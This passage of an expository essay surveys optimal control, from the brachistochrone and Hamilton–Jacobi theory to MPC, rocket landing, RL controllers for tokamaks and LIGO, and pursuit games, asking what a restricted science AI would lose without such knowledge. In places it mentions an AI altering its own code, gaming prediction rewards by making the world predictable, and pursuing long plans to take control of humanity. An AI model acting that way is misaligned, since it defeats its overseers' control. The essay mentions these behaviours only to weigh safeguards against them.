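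Bengio and colleagues suggest excluding such hacking from the experiments the system may consider, and having it reason about a hypothetical world that does not contain its own computations. A plan to alter its own code would make no sense in that world. This seems workable for the system's own code and memory, which designers can list. It is harder for everything else, because the same act, such as reading an old notebook, can be ordinary research in one laboratory and theft in another.

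Bengio and colleagues point out that rewarding accurate predictions over the long run could be worse, because an agent can improve its predictions by making the world more predictable. Rewarding information gain about a fixed question doesn't create that incentive.

How much the objective matters depends on who acts on the proposals. A doctor can refuse a recommendation to test dose 8 next. In a laboratory like A-Lab, the algorithm's choice goes straight to the robots, so safety depends on the guardrail and on which materials and instruments people have made available to the robots.

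## The mathematics that mechanics and optimal control share

Even a science system that never chose an experiment would have to learn mechanics, and much of advanced mechanics uses the same mathematics as optimal control. Optimal control is the branch of sequential decision theory mainly for systems that change continuously, such as a moving vehicle. Both subjects trace back to a puzzle from the 1690s.

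### The fastest slide

In June 1696 Johann Bernoulli, a professor at Groningen, challenged other mathematicians to find the curve along which a body slides from one given point to another in the least time. He called it the brachistochrone, from the Greek for "shortest time". A straight ramp is the shortest route but not the fastest, because a steeper start gives the body more speed sooner. The answer is a cycloid, the curve traced by a point on the rim of a rolling wheel, though Galileo seems to have thought it was an arc of a circle. If the end point is 1 metre lower and 1.57 metres to the side, the slide takes 0.84 seconds on a straight ramp and 0.71 seconds on the cycloid.

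Bernoulli found the answer by treating the body as a ray of light. Pierre de Fermat had explained refraction by assuming light takes the fastest path. Bernoulli divided the space into thin horizontal layers, gave light in each layer the speed a falling body would have there, and used the law of refraction to work out how the path bends between layers.

Sussmann and Willems (1997), in *300 Years of Optimal Control*, argue that Bernoulli's problem marks the birth of optimal control, which most people date to the 1950s. Bernoulli asked for the best path of a body that has to obey a law of motion, whereas earlier problems, such as finding the curve of a given length that encloses the most area, did not involve motion. They admit that their claim is controversial. The more usual view is that the problem started the calculus of variations, the mathematics of finding the best curve, which Leonhard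 Euler and Joseph-Louis Lagrange later turned into a general method.

### Action as a sum along a path

Ordinary motion can also be described as a problem about curves. *The Principle of Stationary Action* explains that, for many mechanical systems, the Lagrangian, L, is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy at each moment. Adding up L over time gives the action of the whole path. On the path a body actually follows, the action is stationary, meaning that a very small change to the path makes almost no difference to the action.

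Suppose someone throws a 1 kg ball straight up and catches it one second later. With gravity at 10 m/s², the ball rises 1.25 metres and the action is −4.17. If it rose to 1 metre or 1.5 metres in the same time, on a path of the same shape, the action would be −4.00. If it stayed in the hand or rose to 2.5 metres, the action would be 0. The real path has the lowest action of these.

### One step of dynamic programming

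Now imagine that someone steers the body. The control is its velocity v, the running cost is L(x, v), and S(x, t) is the least total cost of arriving at position x at time t. To arrive at x at time t + dt, the body must have been at x − v·dt a moment earlier. So

S(x, t + dt) = min over v of [ S(x − v·dt, t) + L(x, v)·dt ]

This is a Bellman equation with costs in place of rewards, and it looks back over the journey instead of ahead.

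Let S_t be the rate at which S changes with time, and S_x the rate at which it changes with position. For a very small dt, the left side is S + S_t·dt, and the first term on the right is S − v·S_x·dt. Subtracting S from both sides and dividing by dt gives

S_t = min over v of [ L(x, v) − v·S_x ]

The last step is to define H(x, p) as the maximum over v of [ p·v − L(x, v) ]. The minimum above is then −H(x, S_x), which gives

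S_t + H(x, S_x) = 0

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which William Rowan Hamilton and Carl Jacobi developed in the 1830s. For a mass m with potential energy U(x), the best velocity is p/m, so p is the momentum and H is the total energy, p²/2m + U.

A 1 kg mass that travels 6 metres in 3 seconds without any forces has an action of 6, a momentum of 2 and an energy of 2. Moving the destination 0.1 metres further away raises the action by about 0.2, and allowing 0.1 seconds more lowers it by about 0.2. The action therefore rises with distance at a rate equal to the momentum and falls with time at a rate equal to the energy.

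### From Hamilton–Jacobi to Bellman

In mechanics the control is the velocity itself. In a control problem, the state x changes at a rate f(x, u), where the control u could be the force from a motor or the angle of a rudder. The brachistochrone is a control problem in which the control is the direction of travel, the speed depends on the depth, and the running cost is 1 per second.

Control engineers usually work with J(x, t), the least cost still to come. On an optimal path, S and J add up to the total cost, and *Discrete Hamilton-Jacobi Theory* (2009) uses this to convert one equation into the other. One step of dynamic programming now gives

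−J_t = min over u of [ L(x, u) + f(x, u)·J_x ]

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) proves that if J solves it with the right final values, any control that attains the minimum at every moment is optimal. Random noise adds a term proportional to the second derivative of J. According to Pesch's *Carathéodory on the Road to the Maximum Principle*, Constantin Carathéodory had already obtained a form of Bellman's equation within the calculus of variations.

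The HJB equation gives the best control in every state, which is more than a single journey needs, and with many variables the curse of dimensionality makes it very hard to solve. It is cheaper to follow one optimal path. Let p = −J_x along that path, and let

H(x, u, p) = p·f(x, u) − L(x, u)

If J is smooth enough, differentiating the HJB equation with respect to x shows that

dx/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x

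while u maximises H at every moment. Together these conditions are Pontryagin's principle, named after Lev Pontryagin, whose group in Moscow announced it in 1958. The two equations have the same form as Hamilton's equations of motion. Engineers call p the costate, and it takes the place of momentum.

| Mechanics | Optimal control |
|---|---|
| velocity | control |
| Lagrangian | running cost |
| action | total cost |
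| momentum | costate |
| Hamilton–Jacobi equation | HJB equation |
| Hamilton's equations | Pontryagin's principle |

### Moving a unit mass

In *An Introduction to Trajectory Optimization*, Kelly (2017) considers a block of mass 1 that slides without friction. The force on the block must move it from rest at position 0 to rest at position 1 in one unit of time, with the smallest possible integral of squared force. This section uses a running cost of ½u², where u is the force. Kelly uses u², which doubles the cost but doesn't change the best path.

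The state consists of the position x and the velocity v, so there are two costates, p and q, and

H = p·v + q·u − ½u²

1. H is largest when u = q, so the force always equals the second costate.
2. H does not depend on x, so p stays constant.
3. The rate of change of q is −∂H/∂v = −p, so the force falls steadily: u = a − p·t for some starting force a.
4. Adding up the force gives a velocity of a·t − ½p·t². Adding up the velocity gives a position of ½a·t² − p·t³/6.
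5. At t = 1 the velocity must be 0 and the position must be 1, which gives a = 6 and p = 12.

The force is therefore 6 − 12t, the path is 3t² − 2t³, and the cost is 6. The block speeds up for the first half of the journey and brakes for the second.

The costate p = 12 is also the rate at which the cost rises with distance, since moving the block a distance d costs 6d², and the derivative of 6d² at d = 1 is 12. H, which stays at 18 throughout, is the rate at which the cost would fall if the block had more time. The momentum and energy of the 1 kg mass played the same roles.

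This solution sets the forces in advance, so it fails if something knocks the block off course. Solving the HJB equation gives a feedback rule, u = 6(1 − x)/T² − 4v/T, where T is the time left, and this rule stays optimal after a knock.

If the motor's force is limited to 5, setting the derivative of H to zero no longer works at the start, because it gives a force of 6, but one can still choose the allowed force that makes H largest. The best plan is to hold the force at 5 for the first 0.11 units of time, lower it steadily to −5, and hold it there for the last 0.11. The cost rises only to 6.05. With a limit of 4, the only possible plan is full force for the first half of the time and full braking for the second, at a cost of 8. With any lower limit, the block can't arrive on time.

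### Where nature differs from a planner

The comparison with steering works only when the real path has the least action. Gray and Taylor (2007), in *When action is not least*, show that this is always true of short enough paths but often fails for longer ones. In those cases, the action is lower than on some nearby paths and higher than on others, but it is never a true maximum. They compare this to a great-circle route from the North Pole, which is the shortest route until it reaches the South Pole. Beyond that point, going around the other side is shorter.

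A weight that bounces on a spring once every 2 seconds follows the path of least action only over intervals shorter than 1 second. A planner that tried to minimise the action over 1.5 seconds would find no best path, because ever wider swings would lower the action without limit. Physicists can still use the Hamilton–Jacobi equation over these longer intervals if S stands for the action of the path the weight actually takes instead of the least action.

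A thrown ball's present position and velocity determine what it does next. The ball doesn't compare paths or choose one, and the stationary action is a mathematical property of the path it follows. Liberzon (2011) opens a textbook with Euler's remark that everything in the universe shows some maximum or minimum because a wise creator made it. Unlike the ball, the controller in a control problem could have acted differently.

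The cost function also has to come from outside. Kelly's second objective for the block is to minimise the absolute work, the total of |u·v| over time.

| Way of moving the block | Squared-force cost | Absolute work |
|---|---|---|
| smooth path, 3t² − 2t³ | 6 | 2.25 |
| full force of 4, then full braking | 8 | 4 |
| sudden start, constant speed, sudden stop | unlimited | 1 |

The plan in the third row is a limiting case that no real motor can quite reach. It is the worst plan by the first objective and the best by the second, and the laws of motion give no reason to prefer either objective.

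### Estimating and steering

Noise is another link between science and control. In this field, "filtering" means estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements, as the decision-maker in a POMDP does, rather than removing documents from training data.

Rudolf Kalman showed that for linear systems with Gaussian noise, optimal filtering and optimal control are two versions of one problem. *Arrow of Time in Estimation and Control* (Kim and Mehta, 2024) describes how he converted one into the other by transposing the system's matrix, swapping inputs and outputs, and reversing time. The same Riccati equation then gives both the uncertainty of the best estimate and the strength of the best control.

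Suppose a quantity drifts at random, so that its variance grows by 1 per hour, and an instrument measures it continuously with a noise level of 4. The variance of the best estimate settles at √(1 × 4) = 2, and the estimate moves towards the measurements at a rate of 2/4 = 0.5 times the difference per hour. Suppose instead that an operator wants to keep a quantity x near zero by changing it at a rate u, and the cost per hour is x² + 4u². The same calculation gives a future cost of 2x² and a best control of u = −0.5x, so anyone who can solve the first problem can do the mathematics for the second.

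Kalman's duality is hard to extend to nonlinear systems. Emanuel Todorov argued in 2008 that it was an artefact of the linear case. Kim and Mehta instead attribute the difficulty to the reversal of time, because the control problem runs backwards from its end while measurements accumulate forwards. *Duality for Nonlinear Filtering II* (2022) presents an exact extension of Kalman's result to nonlinear filtering.

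### Steering by averaging random paths

Physics also helps with some noisy control problems. In *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, Kappen (2008) considers arbitrarily complex systems in which the control enters linearly and has a quadratic cost, and the noise acts in the same directions as the control. Replacing J with −λ·log ψ, where λ grows with the noise, makes the HJB equation linear in ψ. Erwin Schrödinger used a similar substitution to connect the Hamilton–Jacobi equation with quantum mechanics.

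The solution is an average over random paths, called a path integral. A computer can estimate it by simulating many paths driven only by noise and weighting each by exp(−cost/λ). The best control is the weighted average of the paths' first random pushes. For example, if three paths begin with pushes of +1, −1 and −1 and have costs of 1, 2 and 5, the best control is 0.44 when λ = 1. When λ = 0.1, it is almost exactly 1, because the lowest-cost path has nearly all the weight. As the noise disappears, the method gives the same answer as Pontryagin's principle.

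Simulating paths without any guess at the solution can be wasteful. In one of Kappen's tests, most such paths hit a wall, and 100,000 of them gave less accurate estimates than 100 paths that started with a rough guess. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces how the method later spread into robot learning.

Noise can also change which plan is best. Suppose a particle has to pass through one of two narrow gaps, at +1 and −1, after a time T. Kappen's formula for the best steering velocity is

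u = [ tanh(x/(νT)) − x ] / T

where ν is the noise level and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If ν = 1 and the particle is at 0.5, the best velocity with 2 seconds left is −0.13, back towards the middle, because noise may still carry the particle to either gap. With half a second left, it is +0.52, towards the nearer gap. Without noise, the particle should head for the nearer gap from the start.

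### Diffusion models as controllers

Diffusion models, which generate images and other data, solve a similar problem. Developers add noise to real examples and train a neural network to reverse the process. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the score, the direction in which the probability of the noisy data rises fastest. *An optimal control perspective on diffusion-based generative modeling* (Berner, Richter and Ullrich, 2022) shows that the negative logarithm of this probability satisfies an HJB equation, and that the score, scaled by the noise level, is the optimal control. *Generative Diffusion From An Action Principle* (Premkumar, 2023) derives the usual training method from an action principle like those in physics.

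Suppose a model has only two training examples, the numbers +1 and −1, and its training noise builds up at a steady rate ν. If the model has learned the score perfectly, its steering follows Kappen's formula for the two gaps exactly, where T is the amount of noising left to undo. Its output therefore stays near the middle at first and settles on +1 or −1 late in the process.

A network can evidently compute a nearly optimal control without pursuing any goal in the outside world. The system it controls is a noisy image, and the cost function comes from the training data.

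### What a physicist already has

A physicist who has never studied control theory can solve the original unit-mass problem. The calculus of variations shows that the fourth derivative of the position must be zero, so the path is a cubic determined by the conditions at its two ends. The same approach works for many other problems with smooth dynamics, a known cost function and no limits on the control. Developers who wanted to keep this mathematics from a science system would have to remove Hamiltonian mechanics, and probably much of estimation theory and statistical physics too.

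Classical mechanics doesn't cover limits on the control. Sussmann and Willems think Hamilton came close to Pontryagin's principle but missed it because of his notation. He wrote H in terms of position and momentum alone, which hid the velocity. If he had kept the velocity as a separate variable, two conditions that mathematicians already knew would have suggested that the actual velocity maximises H. More than a century passed between Hamilton's equations and Pontryagin's announcement, so the step was probably less obvious than it looks now, although some mathematicians thought Pontryagin's result was only a minor addition to the calculus of variations.

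Another missed connection involves the response field, a quantity that physicists who study noisy systems have used since the 1970s. Most of them regard it as a convenient integration variable. Stamatescu (2026), in *The response field approach to path integral control*, shows that in control problems it plays much the same role as the costate. Its average at the starting time is proportional to the slope of J, and so gives the optimal control.

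Mechanics is also of little use when the choices are separate options or the environment is unknown. The instrument that is either good or drifted has no momentum, and Hamilton's equations can't determine when to recalibrate it, although the Bellman equation can. Mechanics also has nothing like the theory of exploration, because it starts from known laws.

The physicist also lacks a cost function. Experiments can test a Lagrangian in mechanics, because a wrong one predicts the wrong motion. But they can't determine whether squared force or absolute work is the right cost for moving a block, so the physicist has to ask whoever wants the block moved what to minimize.

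## Control theory in aircraft, chemical plants, fusion and robots

Engineers usually know what they want a machine to do, so they have the cost function that a physicist lacks. Control theory helps them turn it into commands for motors, valves and magnets, but they don't always need much of it. James Watt put governors on steam engines in 1788, long before anyone had a general account of feedback, and simple hand-tuned controllers still run much of industry. If most machines needed nothing better, a science system could lose the more advanced theory without much harm.

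### Four standard methods

Feedback means measuring what a system is doing and using the result to correct it. The table shows how the main methods do this.

| Method | What goes in | What it computes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | gap between target and measurement | weighted sum of the gap, its running total and its rate of change | a command |
| Kalman filter | noisy measurements and a model | weighted average of prediction and measurement | an estimate of the state |
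| Linear-quadratic control | linear model, costs and current state | a fixed rule, worked out in advance | a command proportional to the state |
| Model predictive control | model, costs, limits and current state | the best plan up to some horizon, at every step | the first action of the plan |

PID, short for "proportional-integral-derivative", is the most common in industry. If e is the gap between the target and the measurement, the command is

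u = K₁ · e + K₂ · (running total of e) + K₃ · (rate of change of e)

Suppose a reactor should be at 80°C in a room at 20°C, and each 1% of heater power keeps it 1°C warmer than the room. With K₁ = 4 and no other terms, the reactor settles at 68°C, where the 12°C gap gives 48% power, just enough to hold that temperature. The running total adds power until the gap is zero. The rate of change cuts power when the temperature is rising fast, which limits overshoot. The engineer needs no model of the reactor and can find the three constants by trial and error.

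A Kalman filter needs a model. Suppose an aircraft's filter predicts an altitude of 1,000 metres with a variance of 4, and the altimeter reads 1,008 metres with a variance of 12. The filter moves its estimate 4/(4 + 12), or a quarter, of the way towards the reading. The new estimate is 1,002 metres with a variance of 3. The filter then uses the model to predict the next altitude, adds variance for gusts of wind, and repeats the process.

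### Stabilising an unstable system

Let x be a deviation that someone wants to keep at zero, and x′ its rate of change. Suppose that

x′ = x + u

where u is the control. Without control, any deviation doubles every 0.69 units of time. The running cost is x² + u², so both deviations and corrections are expensive.

Linear-quadratic control finds the best rule from the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation of the previous section. For a problem like this one, the future cost has the form P·x². The best control is then the u that minimises x² + u² + 2Px·(x + u), which is u = −Px. Putting this back into the equation gives 1 + 2P − P² = 0, so P = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The rule is therefore

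u = −2.41x

and the system becomes x′ = −1.41x. Deviations now halve every 0.49 units of time. Other rules of the form u = −kx do worse:

| k | What happens to a deviation | Total cost, starting from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | it keeps growing | unlimited |
| 1.5 | it halves every 1.39 units | 3.25 |
| 2.41 | it halves every 0.49 units | 2.41 |
| 4 | it halves every 0.23 units | 2.83 |
| 10 | it halves every 0.08 units | 5.61 |

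An engineer could soon find a nearly optimal k by trying a few values, so the theory saves little work here. It saves much more on larger systems, such as one with ten state variables and four controls. The rule then contains 40 numbers whose best values depend on one another, and the theory gives all of them at once.

The theory can't supply the model, however. If the system is really x′ = 3x + u, the rule u = −2.41x leaves x′ = 0.59x, and the deviation grows until something breaks. Delays can also make control fail. If the controller acts on measurements that are at least one unit of time old, no rule of the form u = −kx will stabilise the original system.

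The X-29, an experimental American aircraft that first flew in 1984, was unstable in this way. Without its computers, a small error in pitch would have doubled in about 0.12 seconds. One unit of time in the example corresponds to about 0.17 seconds, which is less than a pilot's reaction time. So nobody could have flown the X-29 by hand, and its designers had to get the controller right before the first flight.

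When a linear system has Gaussian noise, the best controller applies the linear-quadratic rule to the Kalman filter's estimate. It never explores, because its actions don't affect the estimate's accuracy. Exploration becomes useful if the model itself is uncertain.

### Model predictive control in process plants

*Industrial Model Predictive Control* (Badgwell and Qin, 2002) defines model predictive control (MPC) as a class of algorithms that use an explicit model of the process to compute a series of future adjustments. The controller carries out the first adjustment, measures the result and plans again. Unlike linear-quadratic control, MPC can account for limits such as a maximum pressure or a valve that is already fully open. This is valuable in refineries, which are often most profitable when run close to their limits.

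MPC also shows how far ahead a controller has to look. Applied to x′ = x + u with the same costs, and ignoring everything beyond the horizon, it gives these results:

| Horizon | Resulting k | Total cost, starting from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | unlimited |
| 0.7 | 1.15 | 7.61 |
| 1 | 1.69 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 2.36 | 2.42 |
| no limit | 2.41 | 2.41 |

The controller fails to stabilise the system when its horizon is below about 0.62, because corrections incur a penalty immediately and most of their benefit comes later. With a horizon of 2, the total penalty is within 0.1% of the lowest possible.

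Two industrial groups, at Shell Oil and the French company ADERSA, developed MPC independently in the 1970s. Qin and Badgwell counted more than 4,500 applications worldwide in their 2003 survey. In a more recent reference article, *Model-Predictive Control in Practice*, they write that MPC is still most widely accepted in refining and chemical plants. They describe a typical industrial controller as solving three optimisation problems in sequence: estimating the plant's current state, choosing the best steady operating point within the limits, and planning how to reach it.

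These steps are the same in every plant, and engineers can buy software that performs them, but each plant needs its own model. Engineers usually build this model by moving one valve at a time and recording how temperatures and flows respond. A poor model can make MPC worse than simpler control, and even a good one goes out of date as equipment wears or the raw materials change. Software vendors have therefore worked on ways to monitor performance and update the model automatically.

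### Landing a rocket

Suppose a rocket is 1,000 metres up and falling at 100 metres per second. After allowing for gravity, its engine can slow it by 15 m/s² at full power and by 5 m/s² at the lowest setting. Using the lowest setting all the way brings the rocket to rest on the ground after 20 seconds. Leaving the engine off for 3.4 seconds and then using full power lands it in 12.4 seconds with 25% less fuel. Pontryagin's principle shows that the plan that uses the least fuel always keeps the engine off at first and then runs it at full power until landing.

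The plan leaves no room for error. If the engine starts one second late, the rocket hits the ground at 83 metres per second. If the engine starts on time but produces 5% less thrust than predicted, the rocket hits at 39 metres per second. A real rocket therefore needs a margin, good sensors and a computer that can recalculate the path during the descent.

Recalculating in three dimensions is harder because most rocket engines can't run below a minimum thrust. Fast, reliable methods exist for convex problems, in which the average of any two allowed choices is also allowed. The minimum thrust makes this problem nonconvex, because a strong thrust tilted left and another tilted right can average to one too weak for the engine to produce.

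*Convex Optimization for Trajectory Generation* (2021) describes a solution called lossless convexification. The method adds a variable, σ, that must be at least as large as the thrust, and uses σ instead of the thrust in the engine's limits and the fuel calculation. This makes the problem convex. The new problem allows thrusts below the engine's minimum, but a proof based on Pontryagin's principle shows that, under certain conditions, the optimal trajectory never uses them.

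NASA and Masten Space Systems tested the method on the Xombie rocket, which flew a 750-metre divert manoeuvre. SpaceX also uses convex optimisation to land its Falcon 9 rockets. Newer methods, such as the one in *Sequential Convex Programming for 6-DoF Powered Descent Guidance* (2025), plan the rocket's orientation along with its position and handle constraints that apply only under certain conditions.

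Apollo landed on the Moon using simpler formulas, so a lander can work without this theory. Optimisation adds precision and a much wider choice of landing sites. The theory contributed the proof and the solution method, while the thrust limits, fuel consumption and position estimates came from work on the particular rocket.

### Holding a plasma in place

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that confines a very hot plasma with magnetic fields. Its controller must adjust the currents in many coils at once, and instabilities can grow within milliseconds. Conventional systems reconstruct the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements, then use feedback to correct it.

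In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced most of this with a neural network. They trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, then ran it on a real tokamak, where it turned raw magnetic measurements directly into coil commands. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies the approach to high-performance plasmas at DIII-D, an American tokamak. The training simulator models heat and pressure in the plasma as well as the magnetic fields.

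Others have tried reinforcement learning on tokamaks in China and South Korea. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites work on plasma shape, on pressure, and on avoiding the tearing instability, in which the magnetic field lines break and reconnect. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) studies a narrower task on a Chinese tokamak.

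The learning algorithms in this work are general, and most of the knowledge about plasma is in the simulators. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) combines learning with the type of model that conventional control engineers use. Errors in the model are still a concern, and *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) looks for controllers that can tolerate them.

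Fusion research would continue without reinforcement learning. DIII-D already had a conventional controller for the plasma's shape and position in 2000. But researchers would probably lose some flexibility, because a conventional system can need a lot of redesign for a new plasma shape.

### Quieter mirrors at LIGO

LIGO detects gravitational waves by measuring tiny changes in the distance between mirrors about 4 kilometres apart. Even the loudest signals are equivalent to the mirrors moving only about 10^−19 metres, and ground vibrations are about 10^13 times larger. The mirrors hang from pendulums that filter out most of the vibration. However, the powerful laser beam pushes on the mirrors and makes their alignment unstable, so a feedback controller has to keep them aligned.

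The controller has to correct slow movements, below about 3 Hz, but between 10 and 30 Hz its sensor picks up almost nothing except noise. The controller passes some of this noise on to the mirrors, where it hides gravitational waves in the same range. Those frequencies are important for finding intermediate-mass black holes, and better sensitivity there might double the warning time before two neutron stars collide. Engineers had improved the controller by hand for more than a decade, and progress had stalled.

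In *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to design a new controller for the hardest of these alignment loops.

1. They fed random noise into the actuators, recorded how the mirrors responded, and fitted a linear model.
2. They trained a neural network on simulations of this model, varying the strength of the ground vibrations and shifting the frequency of the unstable motion by up to 20%.
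3. They tested the network in simulation under harsher conditions, then installed it at the LIGO observatory in Livingston, Louisiana, where it ran without any further learning.

The reward was the product of several scores between 0 and 1, which rewarded the network for keeping the mirrors aligned and for adding little noise in certain frequency ranges. Multiplying the scores prevents the network from neglecting one of the goals. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0.05 have an average of 0.68 but a product of 0.05.

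On 5 December 2024, the network controlled the loop for more than ten minutes. It cut controller noise between 10 and 30 Hz by a factor of about 32, and by up to 100 in parts of that range. An earlier version had run for about an hour. The alignment error was about three times as large as with the old controller, but only about a third of what the design allowed. The old controller had added noise by holding the mirrors steadier than necessary.

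This was only one of LIGO's control loops, so how much farther away the observatory can detect signals depends on similar improvements elsewhere. The new controller's noise also varied more over time, which could interfere with searches for signals if the detector became more sensitive. Traditional robust control provides a mathematical guarantee of stability, but Buchli and colleagues have none for their network and relied on simulated tests instead.

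General theory contributed a good deal to the LIGO controller. The learning method was fairly standard, with one network estimating the value function and another learning the policy. Control theory also shows that no controller can suppress noise equally at all frequencies, so the team concentrated on the range that mattered most. Degrave, Buchli and Tracey had worked on the 2022 tokamak controller, and they used much the same training setup for LIGO. To control a different set of mirrors at Caltech, the team changed only the simulation and the reward. This reuse is some of the best evidence that the theory is general know-how. But the model, the noise measurements and the design targets came from people who knew LIGO well.

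Reinforcement learning may not have been essential. Buchli and colleagues also used convex optimisation to design linear controllers with similar predicted performance. They judged these unfit for the real observatory because the controllers reacted too violently to disturbances and were unstable on their own. More work might have fixed these problems, but nobody has shown that it would.

### Robots on a production line

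Factory robots have traditionally repeated fixed movements, with a feedback loop in each joint. Newer robots have to adapt to what they see. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and ordinary-language instructions into movements. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026), DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying ribbons and pipetting liquids. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the task.

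DeepMind also tried the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts this covered or how fast the robot worked. If that rate applied to each bracket separately, the robot would handle 20 in a row correctly only 44% of the time.

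Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, while a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the whole procedure. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes how a model of this type can recognise when a step is finished, check whether it worked and suggest a correction. The model identified the right moment in 91.3% of tests.

Explicit control theory probably contributed less here than in the other cases. Models like this learn mainly from recorded examples, and the theory is mostly in the software that moves each joint to its target position. In *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (Song, 2026), Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, says that a few weeks of additional training improved performance considerably, and that little of that gain was lost on the real production line. Filtering control textbooks out of the training data would therefore do little to stop a model from learning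 to move a robot. A science system could still use a narrower controller for a pipetting robot without learning about ribbons or car parts.

### Control without long plans or exploration

A science system could keep PID control, Kalman filters and linear-quadratic control without learning much about search or exploration. These methods would cover a large share of ordinary engineering. Even the advanced controllers need little search or exploration once they are running. For example, LIGO's neural network responds to the last second of measurements and doesn't experiment on the mirrors.

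Designing a controller is more demanding. LIGO's network learned by trying different actions in a simulator, so a developer who removed all exploration couldn't train a controller that way. But exploration in a simulator of one machine is much easier to contain than exploration in the outside world. Exploring on LIGO's real mirrors would also have been impractical, because a bad enough disturbance can shut the detector down for 30 to 90 minutes.

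The experiments used to build the model would be harder to give up. When engineers feed noise into LIGO's actuators or move a refinery's valves to see what happens, they are exploring in a simple, planned way. People could run these tests and give the science system the data, though this would be slower. Without the tests, most of the methods in this section would have no reliable model to work with.

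A limit on the planning horizon would have to depend on the machine. In the rocket example, the engine has to start 3.9 seconds before the crash would happen, so a planner that looks only 3 seconds ahead would start it too late. LIGO's controller was trained with a discount factor of 0.999, which corresponds to a horizon of about 1,000 steps, or 4 seconds at 256 steps per second. In a chemical plant whose controller acts once a minute, 1,000 steps take almost 17 hours. A limit in steps could therefore be far too strict for one machine and very loose for another.

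A limit in ordinary time works better. A maximum of one day would allow landing a rocket, shaping a plasma, aligning LIGO's mirrors and running most chemical processes. It would still rule out the slow, complex plans for taking control of humanity that worried Bengio and colleagues. It would hurt tasks in which early choices bring benefits much later, such as sending a spacecraft past several planets or scheduling a refinery's maintenance for the year.

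Such a limit would also affect who could run an engineering project. The LIGO team first tested its method on the Caltech mirrors, then tried controllers at Livingston in April, August and December 2024. An AI system managing all of this by itself would have to plan months ahead, but one that trained and tested controllers at the team's request would not.

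## Pursuit and evasion: control against an opponent

The controllers in the previous section dealt with gravity, noise and delays, none of which is a deliberate opponent. Control theory becomes a theory of strategy when a second decision-maker wants the opposite result. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed this theory, which he called differential games, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military. According to *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* (Breitner, 2003), his first paper on it dates from 1951, but the work circulated only inside RAND until he published a book in 1965.

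### One extra term

For a single controller, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation from the section on mechanics is

−J_t = min over u of [ L(x, u) + f(x, u)·J_x ]

J is the least cost still to come, L is the running cost, and f is the rate at which the state x changes under the control u. Now suppose an opponent chooses a second control, w, and wants the cost to be as high as possible. Isaacs's equation is

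−J_t = min over u of max over w of [ L(x, u, w) + f(x, u, w)·J_x ]

The only new term is "max over w". J is now the remaining cost when both sides play as well as they can. Isaacs wrote in the preface to his book that control problems become games "by adjoining an opposing player", and that removing a player turns a game back into a control problem (preface reprinted in the University of St Andrews' *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*).

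The order of "min" and "max" can matter because it determines which player can react to the other's choice. In most pursuit games the order makes no difference, because each player's choice affects the motion separately.

### The simplest chase

Suppose a pursuer with speed 2 chases an evader with speed 1 across an open plane. They start 10 units apart, and both can change direction instantly. The running cost is 1 per unit of time, so J is the time until capture, and it depends only on the distance r between them. The pursuer can shorten r at a rate of 2, and the evader can lengthen it at a rate of 1. Isaacs's equation becomes

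0 = 1 + (1 − 2)·J_r

This gives J_r = 1, so J = r and capture takes 10 units of time. Both players run along the line through their starting positions, the evader for 10 units of distance and the pursuer for 20.

Neither player can do better by changing strategy. If the pursuer waits for 1 unit of time, the gap grows to 11 and capture comes at time 12. If the evader runs at right angles to the line between them and the pursuer keeps running straight towards it, capture comes at time 6.67. The pursuer can therefore guarantee capture within 10 units of time without predicting what the evader will do.

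A pursuer who knew in advance that the evader would run at right angles could do better by aiming ahead, capturing it after 5.77. In *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games*, Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia (2020) point out that once one player's rule is known, the game reduces to an ordinary control problem. But the theory can't supply that rule, so someone has to learn it by studying the opponent.

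### The homicidal chauffeur

In Isaacs's most famous game, a chauffeur tries to run over a pedestrian in an endless car park. The car is faster but has a wide turning circle, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. Weintraub and colleagues explain that researchers used the game to represent military problems in a form they could publish.

Let the pedestrian be a distance y ahead of the car and x to its right. Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game*, choose units in which the car's speed and minimum turning radius are both 1. The relative position then changes at the rates

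x′ = −y·u + μ·sin ψ

y′ = x·u − 1 + μ·cos ψ

where u runs from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right), μ is the pedestrian's speed, and ψ is the pedestrian's direction relative to the car's. From most positions, the car should turn as sharply as possible or drive straight, and the pedestrian should run in a straight line. The difficulty lies in finding where the best choice changes.

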